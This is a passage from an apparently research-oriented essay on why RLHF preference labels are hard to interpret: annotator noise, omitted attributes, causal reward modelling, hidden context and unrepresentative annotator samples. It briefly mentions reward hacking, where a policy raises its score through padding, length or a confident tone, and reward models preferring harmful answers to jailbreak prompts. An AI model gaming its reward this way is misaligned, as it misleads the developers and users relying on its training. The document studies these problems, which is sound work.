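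*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotation data contain many non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no real opinion on the question. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone rated an identical exchange twice and the scores differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, meaning judgments people form on the spot from whatever consideration comes to mind. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model can seem balanced one day and evasive the next.

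The researchers classified each case by whether they could imagine a stable preference about the exchange, so the classification is partly a judgment about the content. Because they selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, the percentages don't measure how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

Their most striking result comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. In simulations with small panels, filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In the detailed analysis, they drew five annotators at a time and counted a rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels drawn only from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11.

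Ordinary noise could produce some of these changes. If 55% of annotators consider a prompt harmful, the majority of a random panel of five will reach the opposite verdict 41% of the time. Removing half of the annotators at random might therefore also change some close verdicts, and the share changed this way would be the natural benchmark for the 18.6%.

The changes also had a direction, which is harder to explain by noise. The more consistent half gave ratings 13.19 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Errors that are too high as often as too low would not shift the average, but random answers on a bounded scale do. If careful people rate a prompt 90 and a careless person answers at random half the time, the careless person's average is 70. In a dataset with mostly harmful prompts, careless people would therefore look permissive.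 Still, random answers that fall equally on both sides of 50 cannot overturn the verdict of a large group that otherwise agrees.

The inconsistent annotators' answers can change that verdict only if they are skewed in one direction. This could happen if people without an opinion (those with "non-attitudes") tend to click low numbers. It could also happen if these annotators sincerely believe that fewer things are harmful, or if they understand "harmful" differently. For example, one annotator might rate how upsetting a prompt is, and another how much damage an answer could do.

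The way inconsistency is measured makes it quite plausible that the people removed and the people kept differ in their views. The measure takes the variance of a person's ratings across different prompts on one theme, such as animal cruelty, and divides it by the variance expected for a random selection of that person's ratings. It does not compare repeated ratings of one prompt. Someone who rates five cruelty prompts at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because they differ in severity can therefore look inconsistent, even if they would give the same answers next month, while someone who rates all five above 90 looks consistent. Removing the first person and keeping the second raises the average harm rating, and in that case the filter selects for strictness.

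The result could therefore arise without non-attitudes, although they may well contribute. It shows that a filter meant to remove noise can change the conclusions about harm drawn from the labels. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering gives a better reward model.

They also discuss the objection that a richer noise model could handle all this. They agree that such models exist, but argue that a developer should respond differently to each cause, discarding answers that reflect no opinion and rewriting questions that people understand differently. This seems right, but the developer first has to know the cause. Consistency checks cannot reveal different interpretations, because a person can apply an unusual reading of "harmful" consistently.

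### What extra data can separate

Hess and Rose suggest explaining scale with measured information about the respondent or the task, or with answers to extra questions, such as how engaged people were in the survey. For annotators, the measurements might include time of day, position in a long session, or results on attention checks. Repeated labels and response times can also help, under the assumptions described earlier.

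Personal characteristics are the weakest of these. Age might affect both attention and taste, and if a model includes age only in the scale term, the estimated effect on scale will combine the two. Hess and Train make the same criticism of studies that put demographic variables in the scale term. Personal characteristics may also predict very little. In PluriHarms, demographic, political and psychological variables explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency.

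Additional structure can help separate tastes from errors when there are only a few distinct tastes. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, looks for the explanation that uses few preference orderings and leaves few choices unexplained. In a constructed example, diners order from various menus and reverse their preferences when frog legs are on the menu, because frog legs signal a skilled chef. One ordering explains 47% of their choices, two explain 93%, and a third adds only about 3 percentage points. The drop in the gain, from 46 points to about 3, suggests two real preferences plus some errors. Using a single ordering would classify more than half of the choices as mistakes, while explaining every choice would take six orderings.

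The method works if the preferences are few and clearly different and the errors follow no common pattern. As with repeated labels, errors with a shared cause would look like another preference. The method also needs many choices from a limited set of alternatives. Annotators seldom see the same text twice, so a developer would first have to group responses into types, such as brief or detailed. Liang shows that recording the context of each choice can make it possible to recover the preferences themselves. In the example, this would mean recording whether frog legs were on the menu.

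A developer could get firmer evidence by randomly assigning annotators to short or long sessions, so that both groups have the same tastes on average, and estimating the weights for each group. If long sessions halve both weights, for example from $(2,-1)$ to $(1,-0.5)$, fatigue has probably added noise. If they change only the weight on length, tired annotators have probably become less willing to read. The comparison still does not show how noisy any one annotator is.

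Testing whether annotators interpret a question differently requires a separate experiment. One group could rate prompts for "harm" and another for the damage that a full answer would make possible. If the second group disagrees less among themselves, part of the original disagreement was probably about what the question meant.

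## Different tastes and missing attributes

Annotators can appear to have different tastes when they differ only in scale, or when they judge different kinds of text and the choice model omits an attribute that affects their choices. For example, an annotator who usually picks the longer answer may like long answers, or the longer answers in that annotator's pairs may have been better in a way the analyst did not record.

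A designed experiment mostly rules out missing attributes as the explanation. In the electricity survey, the researchers varied the attributes separately and built every household's choice situations in the same way. The offers had no hidden properties that could have been better for one household than for another. If one household responds more strongly to price than another, the cause must be the households' tastes, the noise in their answers, or what they inferred about the offers beyond what the card stated.

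This protection weakens when researchers build the options from a respondent's own past choices, a practice that Guevara and Hess (2019) discuss. Suppose a driver uses a certain road partly for its scenery, and a researcher makes that road slower on the card to see when the driver would switch. The card leaves out the scenery, so a driver who keeps choosing the road for its scenery will seem not to mind delay.

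### Two groups that do not exist

Suppose every annotator values a correct answer at 2 and an extra 100 words at −0.5. In every pair, one answer is 100 words longer than the other. On mathematics prompts, the longer answer is correct and the shorter one is wrong. On chat prompts, both are correct. The longer answer then wins

$$\sigma(2-0.5)=82\%\ \text{of mathematics pairs and}\ \ \sigma(-0.5)=38\%\ \text{of chat pairs.}$$

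All the annotators have the same tastes, but half label only mathematics and half label only chat. An analyst knows who made each choice and how long each answer was, but not which answers were correct. A latent class model with two classes and length as the only attribute fits these data perfectly, but it wrongly separates the annotators into half who like length, with a weight of 1.5, and half who dislike it, with a weight of −0.5.

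Collecting more choices from each annotator makes the analyst more confident in the mistake. If a mathematics annotator picks the longer answer in 16 of 20 choices, the model assigns a 99.9% probability that this person belongs to the class that prefers longer answers. A developer who then sent this person long chat answers would be wrong 62% of the time.

If every annotator labelled a random half-and-half mix of prompts, each would pick the longer answer about 60% of the time and the two classes would disappear. But a logit fitted to length would still give length a weight of about 0.4, which has the wrong sign, because random assignment of prompts separates differences between people from differences between prompts but doesn't separate length from correctness.

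That requires pairs in which length and correctness are uncorrelated, as in the earlier example of sources and length. If only the longer answer were correct in half of the pairs and only the shorter one in the other half, the longer answer would win 45% of the time. The estimated weight on length would be −0.21, which is too close to zero but has the right sign, because the missing attribute now acts as noise.

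Recording correctness does not by itself show whether annotators' tastes differ. With correctness in the model, a single class with weights of 2 on correctness and −0.5 on an extra 100 words fits all the choices. Two classes fit them equally well if the mathematics annotators have weights of 1 and 0.5, because only the sum of the two weights affects those annotators' choices. The data can rule out the two-class explanation only if some mathematics pairs vary correctness and length separately.

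In *Beyond the Endogeneity Bias*, Chintagunta, Dubé and Goh (2005) found a similar problem in shopping records of households' brand choices. The brands had characteristics that changed from week to week and that the researchers could not observe. Ignoring those characteristics biased the estimated average response to price. It could also inflate the estimated differences between households, making individual targeting look more profitable than it is. Personalized language models also rely on estimates of how much preferences differ between people.

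### How econometricians correct for missing attributes

Econometricians call an attribute endogenous when it is correlated with the random term, which contains everything the model leaves out. Price is the usual example, because companies tend to charge more for products with qualities that buyers see but that are missing from the researchers' data.

Petrin and Train (2009), in *A Control Function Approach to Endogeneity in Consumer Choice Models*, show how badly a missing attribute can distort an estimate. They studied how 11,810 American households in 172 local markets chose between an antenna, basic cable, premium cable and a satellite dish. Their data did not include the quality of the cable programmes. Without a correction for this omission, the price coefficient was −0.020 for the lowest of five income groups and positive for the top three, which would mean that households in those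 three groups preferred to pay more. With the correction, it was negative for every group and −0.100 for the lowest.

One remedy gives each product in each market its own constant, which absorbs whatever makes the product attractive to everyone there, recorded or not. The constant also absorbs the effect of price, which the researcher then has to recover in a further step using an instrument. The method needs many choices per product to estimate the constants accurately. If the endogenous attribute varies with every observation, each observation needs its own constant. Petrin and Train (2003) note in *Omitted Product Attributes in Discrete Choice Models* that the data then cannot separate the constants from the other parameters.

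Annotation data usually have this last problem, because most responses appear in only one comparison. A constant for each language model would account for differences in average accuracy between models, but not for differences between one model's good and bad answers.

An instrument is a variable that shifts the endogenous attribute, has no direct effect on choices, and is unrelated to the missing attributes. For the price of cable in one town, Petrin and Train used the average price the same company charged in other towns. This works if those prices reflect the company's costs, but fails if the company advertises everywhere at once, because the advertising could raise both demand and prices in all the towns. When they replaced this instrument, the price coefficient moved in the direction expected if shared demand had affected the original estimate.

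A control function uses the instrument in two steps. The researcher regresses price on the instrument and the observed attributes $z$, and keeps the residual $\mu$:

$$p_{j}=\gamma' z_{j}+\mu_{j}.$$

A large residual means that the product costs more than its recorded attributes and the instrument can explain, which suggests that it has good qualities missing from the data. The researcher then adds the residual to utility as an extra variable with its own coefficient:

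$$U_{nj}=V_{nj}+\lambda\mu_{j}+\tilde\varepsilon_{nj}.$$

With the residual held constant, the remaining variation in price no longer depends on the missing qualities. *Addressing Endogeneity in Discrete Choice Models* (2010) describes this as the main technique when endogeneity arises at the level of each observation, which is where it arises in annotation.

In the length example, a developer could randomly instruct the language model to write 100 words more than usual. Suppose the instruction does not affect correctness, and correct answers are otherwise 100 words longer than incorrect ones. The residual from the first step then shows which answer is correct, and the second step recovers the true weights of −0.5 on length and 2 on the residual.

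The weak point is the assumption that the instruction affects choices only through length. A model told to write more may also show more of its working and make fewer mistakes, so the instruction could affect choices through correctness too. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends instrumental variables against reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score through length or a confident tone without giving people what they want. That recommendation is hard to follow without a good instrument, and a developer who can change only the length of an answer could ask people to compare the edited answers instead.

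Standard instrumental-variable methods also assume that the missing attribute adds to utility without interacting with the others. Gandhi, Kim and Petrin, in *Identification and Estimation in Discrete Choice Demand Models*, tested this assumption on a well-known car sales dataset and rejected it. Estimated demand became significantly more sensitive to price once they allowed for the interaction. Interactions seem at least as likely in text, where extra length may be welcome in a correct proof but irritating in a wrong one.

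### Causal models of annotation

A reward model takes the prompt as input, whereas a latent class model fitted on length does not. The reward model could therefore learn that longer answers win on mathematics prompts, even if it treats all annotators as having the same tastes. But if each annotator sees only one kind of prompt, the data cannot separate the effect of the annotator from the effect of the prompt.

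Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, analyse this problem using the theory of causal inference. They treat the prompt and the two responses as a treatment and the label as its outcome. Labels then show what people would choose if given other texts, provided that

- the recorded label is the person's actual choice between the texts shown;
- who receives which texts is unrelated to their preferences; and
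- every combination of relevant features has some chance of appearing.

User-written prompts can easily violate the second condition. In an example from the paper, medical experts ask about obscure topics, get answers full of jargon, and like such answers more than other people do. A developer who knows which users are experts can adjust for expertise, but only if experts and non-experts sometimes judge the same kinds of text.

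Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens without this overlap, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In the original data, annotators who judged helpfulness saw mostly ordinary requests, while those who judged harmlessness saw mostly attempts to get harmful answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added artificial labels so that each pair had a label for both goals. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could therefore train reward models on data in which the goal matched the type of prompt to varying degrees, then test them on mismatched cases.

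The reward models received the goal as an input. When goal and prompt type matched perfectly in training, all three designs did well on new matching cases but scored just below 55% on mismatched ones, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy rose as the training data included more mismatched cases. Two changes to the network also helped: a shared representation of the text with a separate output for each goal, and a penalty that discouraged this representation from revealing the annotator's goal. Neither helped when the training data had no mismatched cases. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call random allocation of texts across a representative population the gold standard.

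The experiment gave the reward models a record of each annotator's goal, which developers seldom have. Random allocation also has a drawback when users label responses to their own prompts, because nobody else knows as well what they wanted. A compromise that keeps this knowledge is to let people label responses to their own prompts and also have everyone judge a small shared set of pairs. In the length example, the mathematics and chat annotators would make the same choices on the shared pairs, so the apparent difference between the two groups would disappear.

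Changing only the reward model seems to bring modest gains. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), a causal reward model raised the accuracy of trained policies' final answers to mathematics problems by 1.5% on familiar benchmarks and 1.1% on unfamiliar ones. The policies also showed fewer signs of reward hacking during training.

### Taste distributions over learned features

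Even with perfect overlap, a distribution of tastes over learned features is hard to interpret. Mixing the features with an invertible matrix $A$, as described earlier, leaves every annotator's predicted choices unchanged if the weights change to match:

$$\beta_n'\phi=\big((A')^{-1}\beta_n\big)'\,(A\phi).$$

If tastes have mean $b$ and covariance matrix $\Omega$ for the old features, they have mean $(A')^{-1}b$ and covariance $(A')^{-1}\Omega A^{-1}$ for the new ones.

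Suppose half of the annotators have weights $(2,1)$ on two features and half have $(2,-1)$. They all like the first feature and are split over the second. If we replace the first feature with the sum of the two, the weights become $(2,-1)$ and $(2,-3)$, so everyone seems to dislike the second feature. An analyst who reported that half of the annotators like the second feature would be describing one arbitrary version of the network.

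Grouping annotators by the distance between their weights has the same problem. Ana, Ben and Chloe had weights of $(2,-1)$, $(1,-0.5)$ and $(2,0.5)$ on a cited source and on length in hundreds of words. Ana's weights are closer to Ben's (a distance of 1.12) than to Chloe's (1.50). If length is measured in units of fifty words, the second weight halves, and Ana's weights are closer to Chloe's (0.75) than to Ben's (1.03). The analyst can at least explain the choice of unit for a stated attribute, but learned features have no natural units.

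Some quantities do not depend on the version. For two given texts with feature difference $d$, the variance of the utility gap across annotators, $d'\Omega d$, is the same for every $A$, and so is the share of annotators who prefer one text to the other. A developer can therefore ask how many people would prefer this answer without its bullet points, but the number who like feature 347 depends on the version.

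### Features that divide annotators

A learned representation may also leave out the features that people disagree about. Suppose half of the annotators give lists a weight of 2 and the other half give them −2. When two answers differ only in whether they use a list, each annotator chooses the format they prefer 88% of the time, but lists win half the time in the pooled labels. Detecting lists therefore doesn't help a reward model predict the pooled labels for these pairs, so training does not favor keeping the feature.

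The split does not have to be exactly even. If 60% of annotators like lists and 40% dislike them equally strongly, lists win 58% of the pooled comparisons. Knowing which answer has the list then lowers the average log loss by 0.012. Knowing both this and whether the annotator likes lists would lower it by 0.328, about 28 times as much.

This becomes a problem when a developer trains a reward model on pooled labels, freezes its features and then fits a mixed logit or personal weights on top. If the frozen features do not distinguish lists from prose, collecting more choices per person will not reveal the two camps. Pretrained networks encode a good deal about format, and further training may not erase it, but the pooled loss does not penalize losing it. One safeguard is to use embeddings that do not come from a reward model trained on pooled labels, as Movva and colleagues did when they found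 the disagreement about prose. Another is to train the features with a separate output for each annotator or group, which requires identifiers for them.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, examine how the choice of features affects pooled rewards. Let $\bar p$ be the pooled probability that one response beats another, and let $\tilde p_\phi$ be the average of $\bar p$ over all pairs that the features cannot tell apart. They prove that a reward's loss, beyond the lowest loss possible with full knowledge of $\bar p$, is

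$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p_\phi)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p_\phi\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}},$$

where $\Delta r$ is the difference between the two rewards. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as identical. The agreement cost arises when no single score can reproduce the pooled choices.

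In their example, response 1 beats response 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1, each two-thirds of the time. Three equally large groups with firm rankings of 1–2–3, 2–3–1 and 3–1–2 could produce this cycle. If the features cannot distinguish response 1 from response 3, the reward model must wrongly predict an even split between them. If the features distinguish all three, the model still cannot score 1 above 2, 2 above 3 and 3 above 1 all at once.

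Dong and colleagues conclude that richer features reduce the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost. In the example, however, the best reward predicts an even split for every pair with either set of features, so the total loss is the same and the features only change whether it counts as embedding loss or agreement cost. More generally, richer features allow every reward that coarser ones do, so with unlimited data and a flexible final layer they cannot make the best total loss worse. In experiments on simulated choices, ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, but this probably reflects how the rewards were fitted.

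The split is still useful because the two parts need different remedies: better features can reduce the embedding loss, while a high agreement cost calls for more than one reward. But neither part measures the loss from omitting a perfectly divisive feature. Suppose lists are perfectly divisive and two answers differ only in whether they use one. Then $\bar p$ is one half, so features that ignore lists have no embedding loss on that pair, and a constant reward has no agreement cost.

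### Testing for hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning to detect influences on labels that are missing from a reward model's input. Instead of one score, the model gives each response a distribution of utilities. In the simpler version this is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and response $a$ beats $b$ with probability

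$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of utility values. The test for hidden context resembles the $r^2$ of a regression:

$$r^2=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mu)}{\operatorname{Var}(\mu)+\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]} .$$

An $r^2$ near 1 means that the text accounts for most of the variation in utility. On Anthropic's data, the normal version gave 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. The other version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The mixture showed up in both versions as a lower value for the combined labels, but the values differed so much between versions that a single $r^2$ is hard to interpret without a comparison.

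The distributions can also be used to score answers more cautiously. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of one safe and one harmful answer to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. Scoring each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution reduced this to 13.4% with the better version, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

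We can't tell from a low $r^2$ what is missing. A response whose utility is higher by 1 has an 84% chance of winning if the combined standard deviation is 1, and 69% if it is 2. Opposing tastes, different instructions, or careless annotators could each explain the lower figure. The normal version also assumes that the utilities of the two responses are independent, although someone who likes lists will like them in both answers.

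### Why annotators disagree

Several labels on the same pair provide more direct evidence. All annotators of a pair read the same two texts, so they cannot disagree because some of them saw better long answers, which is what produced the two false groups. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied such labels in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, a dataset with three to five annotators per pair. They set aside pairs where annotators had only slight preferences or saw ties. Annotators still disagreed about which response was better on 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's.

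The researchers then read samples of these pairs and assigned one or more causes to each:

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

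Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The table supports this for aesthetic taste and format, but other rows are less clear. When a prompt has several interpretations, two people with identical tastes can disagree because they are answering different questions. When a response contains an error, one annotator may have missed it. Length is the easiest difference for a researcher to see, but the annotators may have been reacting to the content of the extra words. The researchers agreed only moderately about the causes (kappa 0.58 to 0.59).

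They also tested whether reward models can predict which pairs of responses people disagree about. Models that give a single score did slightly worse than chance when the size of the reward gap was used as the predictor, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.40 and 0.49. The standard version of distributional preference learning reached 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, but it predicted individual preferences much less accurately than ordinary reward models did. A revised version, which also learned from ties and from how strongly annotators preferred a response, reached 0.62 and 0.58 without that loss of accuracy. The text of a pair therefore gives only a weak indication of whether people will disagree about it.

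### When a good prediction is enough

These problems may not matter to a developer who only needs the reward model to predict choices well. In the length example, the two false classes predict perfectly as long as the same annotators keep judging the same kinds of pairs, so they would be good enough for forecasting next month's labels or finding labels that look like data-entry mistakes.

Ordinary testing favours the wrong explanation. On held-out mathematics pairs, a model that rewards length picks the winner 82% of the time, while a model with the true weight on length but no information about correctness picks it 18% of the time. Ebbes, Papies and van Heerde (2011), in *The sense and non-sense of holdout sample validation*, make the same point about regression. If an attribute is endogenous in both the original and the held-out data, the test favours the uncorrected estimates. They recommend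 testing on data where the attribute is exogenous.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's other experiment shows how much an ordinary test can miss. They trained reward models on artificial labels that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction following three quarters, and varied how closely the two went together in the training data. They then measured accuracy on new pairs:

| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
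|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same correlation in the test | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Negative correlation in the test | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would see almost no problem. In the UltraFeedback dataset, the actual correlation is 0.63.

The explanation matters once someone uses the model in a way that breaks the old pattern, as policy training does directly. A reward of 1.5 points for every 100 words gives an incorrect mathematics answer 4.5 extra points for 300 words of padding, although the padding would lower the answer's value to annotators by 1.5 points. Personalization also breaks the pattern, by giving the mathematics annotators long answers to chat prompts.

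A suitable test can be small. The developer could take fifty mathematics prompts, write two correct answers to each, and pad one answer in each pair without adding anything useful. The fitted reward predicts that the padded answer will win 82% of the time, whereas the annotators in the example would choose it 38% of the time. Fifty pairs are plenty to tell these rates apart.

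## Whose preferences the sample represents

Even a reward model that passes such a test describes the preferences of the people who supplied its labels, and the developer usually wants to know about other people too. The target population is everyone whose preferences the estimate should describe, such as all adults in a country or all users of a chatbot. The safest way to learn about them is a probability sample, in which the researcher draws people at random and every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. An opt-in panel is made up of people who have signed up to take surveys, and a convenience workforce is whoever a company can readily hire. People partly select themselves into both, and nobody knows how likely any given person was to take part.

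### When an unrepresentative sample does no harm

A sample can look nothing like the population and still give the right coefficients. Robbennolt, Pendyala and Bhat, in *Data Collection, Weighting, and Modeling Techniques to Estimate Unbiased Population Parameters*, prove this for choices between two options under two conditions. The model must be correct, and selection may depend only on variables in the model. Let $\omega_n$ be 1 if person $n$ is in the sample and 0 otherwise, let $x_n$ list the variables in the model, and let $y_n$ be the person's choice. The condition on selection is

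$$P(\omega_n=1\mid x_n,y_n)=P(\omega_n=1\mid x_n).$$

Among people with the same $x_n$, those who would choose one option must be as likely to take part as those who would choose the other.

To fit the model, software looks for the coefficients at which everyone's scores add up to zero, where the score $s_n(\beta)$ is the slope of person $n$'s log-likelihood. If the model is correct, the expected score at the true coefficients is zero for every value of $x_n$. Therefore

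$$E\big[\omega_n s_n(\beta)\big]=E\Big[P(\omega_n=1\mid x_n)\,E\big[s_n(\beta)\mid x_n\big]\Big]=0 .$$

Uneven selection changes only how much each of these zeros counts.

A representative sample may even be a poor choice. Robbennolt and colleagues simulated a population in which 5% of people had a particular characteristic, and drew samples of 500. Raising that group's share of the sample from 5% to 15% cut the standard error of its coefficient from 0.28 to 0.17, and the estimates were still centred on the true value. Weighting the sample back to the population's proportions would also give consistent but noisier coefficients. To predict what share of the population would choose an option, a researcher can apply the unweighted coefficients to the population's mix of characteristics.

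Logit also tolerates one kind of selection that breaks the condition. Suppose users approve or disapprove of single answers, and dissatisfied users are twice as likely as satisfied users to click a button. The odds of approval in the sample are then half the true odds for every kind of answer, so the fitted intercept falls by $\log 2=0.69$ and the other coefficients stay the same. *The Logit Model and Response-Based Samples* advises against relying on this result unless the researcher really believes the logit form, and suggests a weighted estimator instead.

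### When selection depends on tastes

If all annotators had the same tastes, 40 contractors could stand in for the whole world. But tastes differ, and an ordinary reward model contains no variables that describe the annotator. Let $g(\beta)$ be the distribution of tastes in the target population, and $a(\beta)$ the probability that someone with tastes $\beta$ becomes an annotator. The distribution among annotators is

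$$g_A(\beta)=\frac{a(\beta)\,g(\beta)}{\int a(b)\,g(b)\,db}.$$

A mixed logit can at best recover $g_A$, even with a long panel for every annotator. This distribution matches $g$ only if $a$ is the same for all tastes, which researchers cannot check from the labels because people who never annotate leave none.

Suppose people under 40 make up 80% of annotators but only 50% of users. They choose the shorter of two answers 70% of the time, and everyone else does so 30% of the time. Short answers win

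$$0.8\times0.7+0.2\times0.3=62\%$$

of the workforce's comparisons. Among users, the figure is

$$0.5\times0.7+0.5\times0.3=50\% .$$

With one label from each of 100,000 annotators, the margin of error around 62% would be only 0.3 percentage points. The developer would be almost certain that short answers are more popular, although users are evenly divided.

Adding age to the model solves the problem in this example. A logit with a separate coefficient for each age group estimates the 70% and the 30% regardless of how many annotators each group has, and the developer can average them using each group's share of users. Weighting the labels gives the same answer, a 50% share of wins for short answers. Each label's weight is its group's share of users divided by that group's share of annotators, which is 0.625 for people under 40 and 2.5 for everyone else.

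### What weighting cannot fix

Weighting reduces precision. In this example, 1,000 weighted labels from different people are about as informative as 640 from a sample with the right proportions. The loss is greater when a few people supply all the labels. In a workforce of 40 people, the eight aged over 40 would carry half the total weight. If individual rates of choosing short answers vary within each age group with a standard deviation of 25 points, the weighted figure has a standard error of about 5 points, no matter how many pairs each person judges.

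A more serious problem is that annotators may differ from other people of the same age. Suppose older annotators choose short answers 40% of the time, but older people in general choose them 30% of the time. If half the population is older and younger people choose short answers 70% of the time, weighting by age gives an overall rate of 55% instead of the correct 50%. Robbennolt and colleagues describe the same problem in a survey about electric vehicles, which attracts people with an interest in transport technology that demographics do not capture. They propose modelling participation and choices jointly, which requires information about people who did not take part. Weighting also cannot represent a group that has no annotators.

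Weighting also does not turn a pooled coefficient into the average taste because, as shown earlier, pooled choices do not determine that average. Similarly, in regression, weighted and unweighted estimates are different averages of the effects when those effects vary between people, as a post on the World Bank's *Development Impact* blog explains. Solon, Haider and Wooldridge (2013), in *What Are We Weighting For?*, therefore advise researchers to decide on their purpose before they weight. Researchers need weights to describe a population from an unrepresentative sample, but often do not need them to estimate a causal effect.

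Still, weighting can help when the relevant characteristics are known. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) reports that models for detecting offensive language performed worse when their training labels came from unrepresentative annotators. Repeating some annotators' labels to match the population improved the models' calibration without new annotation. The paper recommends using social science research to find characteristics that affect both who annotates and how they label, then weighting on those. This requires developers to record the characteristics during collection, which rules out the method for most older preference datasets.

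### Who annotates

The datasets differ greatly in how they found their annotators:

| Source | People | Recruitment | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 | Contractors who passed OpenAI's screening tests | None; chosen partly for agreement with the researchers |
| HH-RLHF | About 115 | Crowd workers, chosen mainly for the quality of their dialogues | None |
| PRISM | 1,500 | Prolific, an online opt-in panel | UK and US samples matched to census data on age, ethnicity and gender |
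| Community Alignment | 3,603 | A data-labelling platform in five countries | 2,215 people in subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity |
| LMArena | Unknown | Volunteers who visit the website | None |

Companies have published few details about their current annotation workforces, and the InstructGPT and HH-RLHF teams, which date from 2022, are weak evidence about them. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Google's 2023 report on its Gemini models says the company considered gender, age and ethnicity in "certain data creation" work. The Google report does not make clear whether this included preference data, or how the company selected and trained annotators.

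*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a much more deliberate design. Prolific offered census-matched samples only for the United Kingdom and the United States. Elsewhere, its members were concentrated in Europe and North America, so the researchers set up 33 separate country studies with quotas for each world region. The participants were born in 75 countries, but they are disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all speak English. The two census-matched samples also skew the whole dataset towards those two countries.

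Community Alignment covers the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of its comparisons are not in English. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) avoid calling its balanced subsets representative because they did not match them on education or region. They use that word only for a separate survey, in which the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the same five countries and matched them on education and region as well.

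That survey also showed that a good sample of people is not enough if the responses they choose among express too narrow a range of values. Participants chose among four responses to everyday requests, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. Their choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, they nearly always leaned towards secular values and self-expression. In 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four ordinary responses from one model contained none that favoured tradition, or none that favoured economic and physical security. For Community Alignment, the researchers therefore asked a model to write several responses at once that represent diverse values. In their tests, this raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%.

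Volunteer voters are the hardest group to describe. Nobody can weight LMArena's voters to match a population without knowing who they are. When Kirk and colleagues applied the same ranking method to PRISM and to LMArena's votes, OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and some open models did better. The two sources differ in topics and incentives as well as in people, so the comparison does not show how much the sample of people matters.

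### Changing the raters and retraining the model

To find out how the choice of raters affects a model, a researcher has to keep the texts the same, change the raters and retrain the model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. All the responses came from one model without safety filtering. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did.

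The researchers then used DPO to train separate versions of seven language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' responses.

| Feedback compared | Quality scored | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

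All three differences are fairly small but statistically significant, so the composition of the workforce affects the trained model. Using every rating instead of the majority view on each response changed toxicity by 0.084, more than twice as much as switching from men's ratings to women's. Agreement on toxicity within each group was also low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 to 0.44), so a rater's group is a weak guide to their individual views.

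The scores are also hard to interpret as better or worse. GPT-4o-mini applied a single standard of emotional awareness to every model and agreed with human experts 85% of the time. A model trained on Black participants' ratings could score lower by that standard and still suit Black users better. To test this, the researchers would have had to ask members of each group to compare the trained models.

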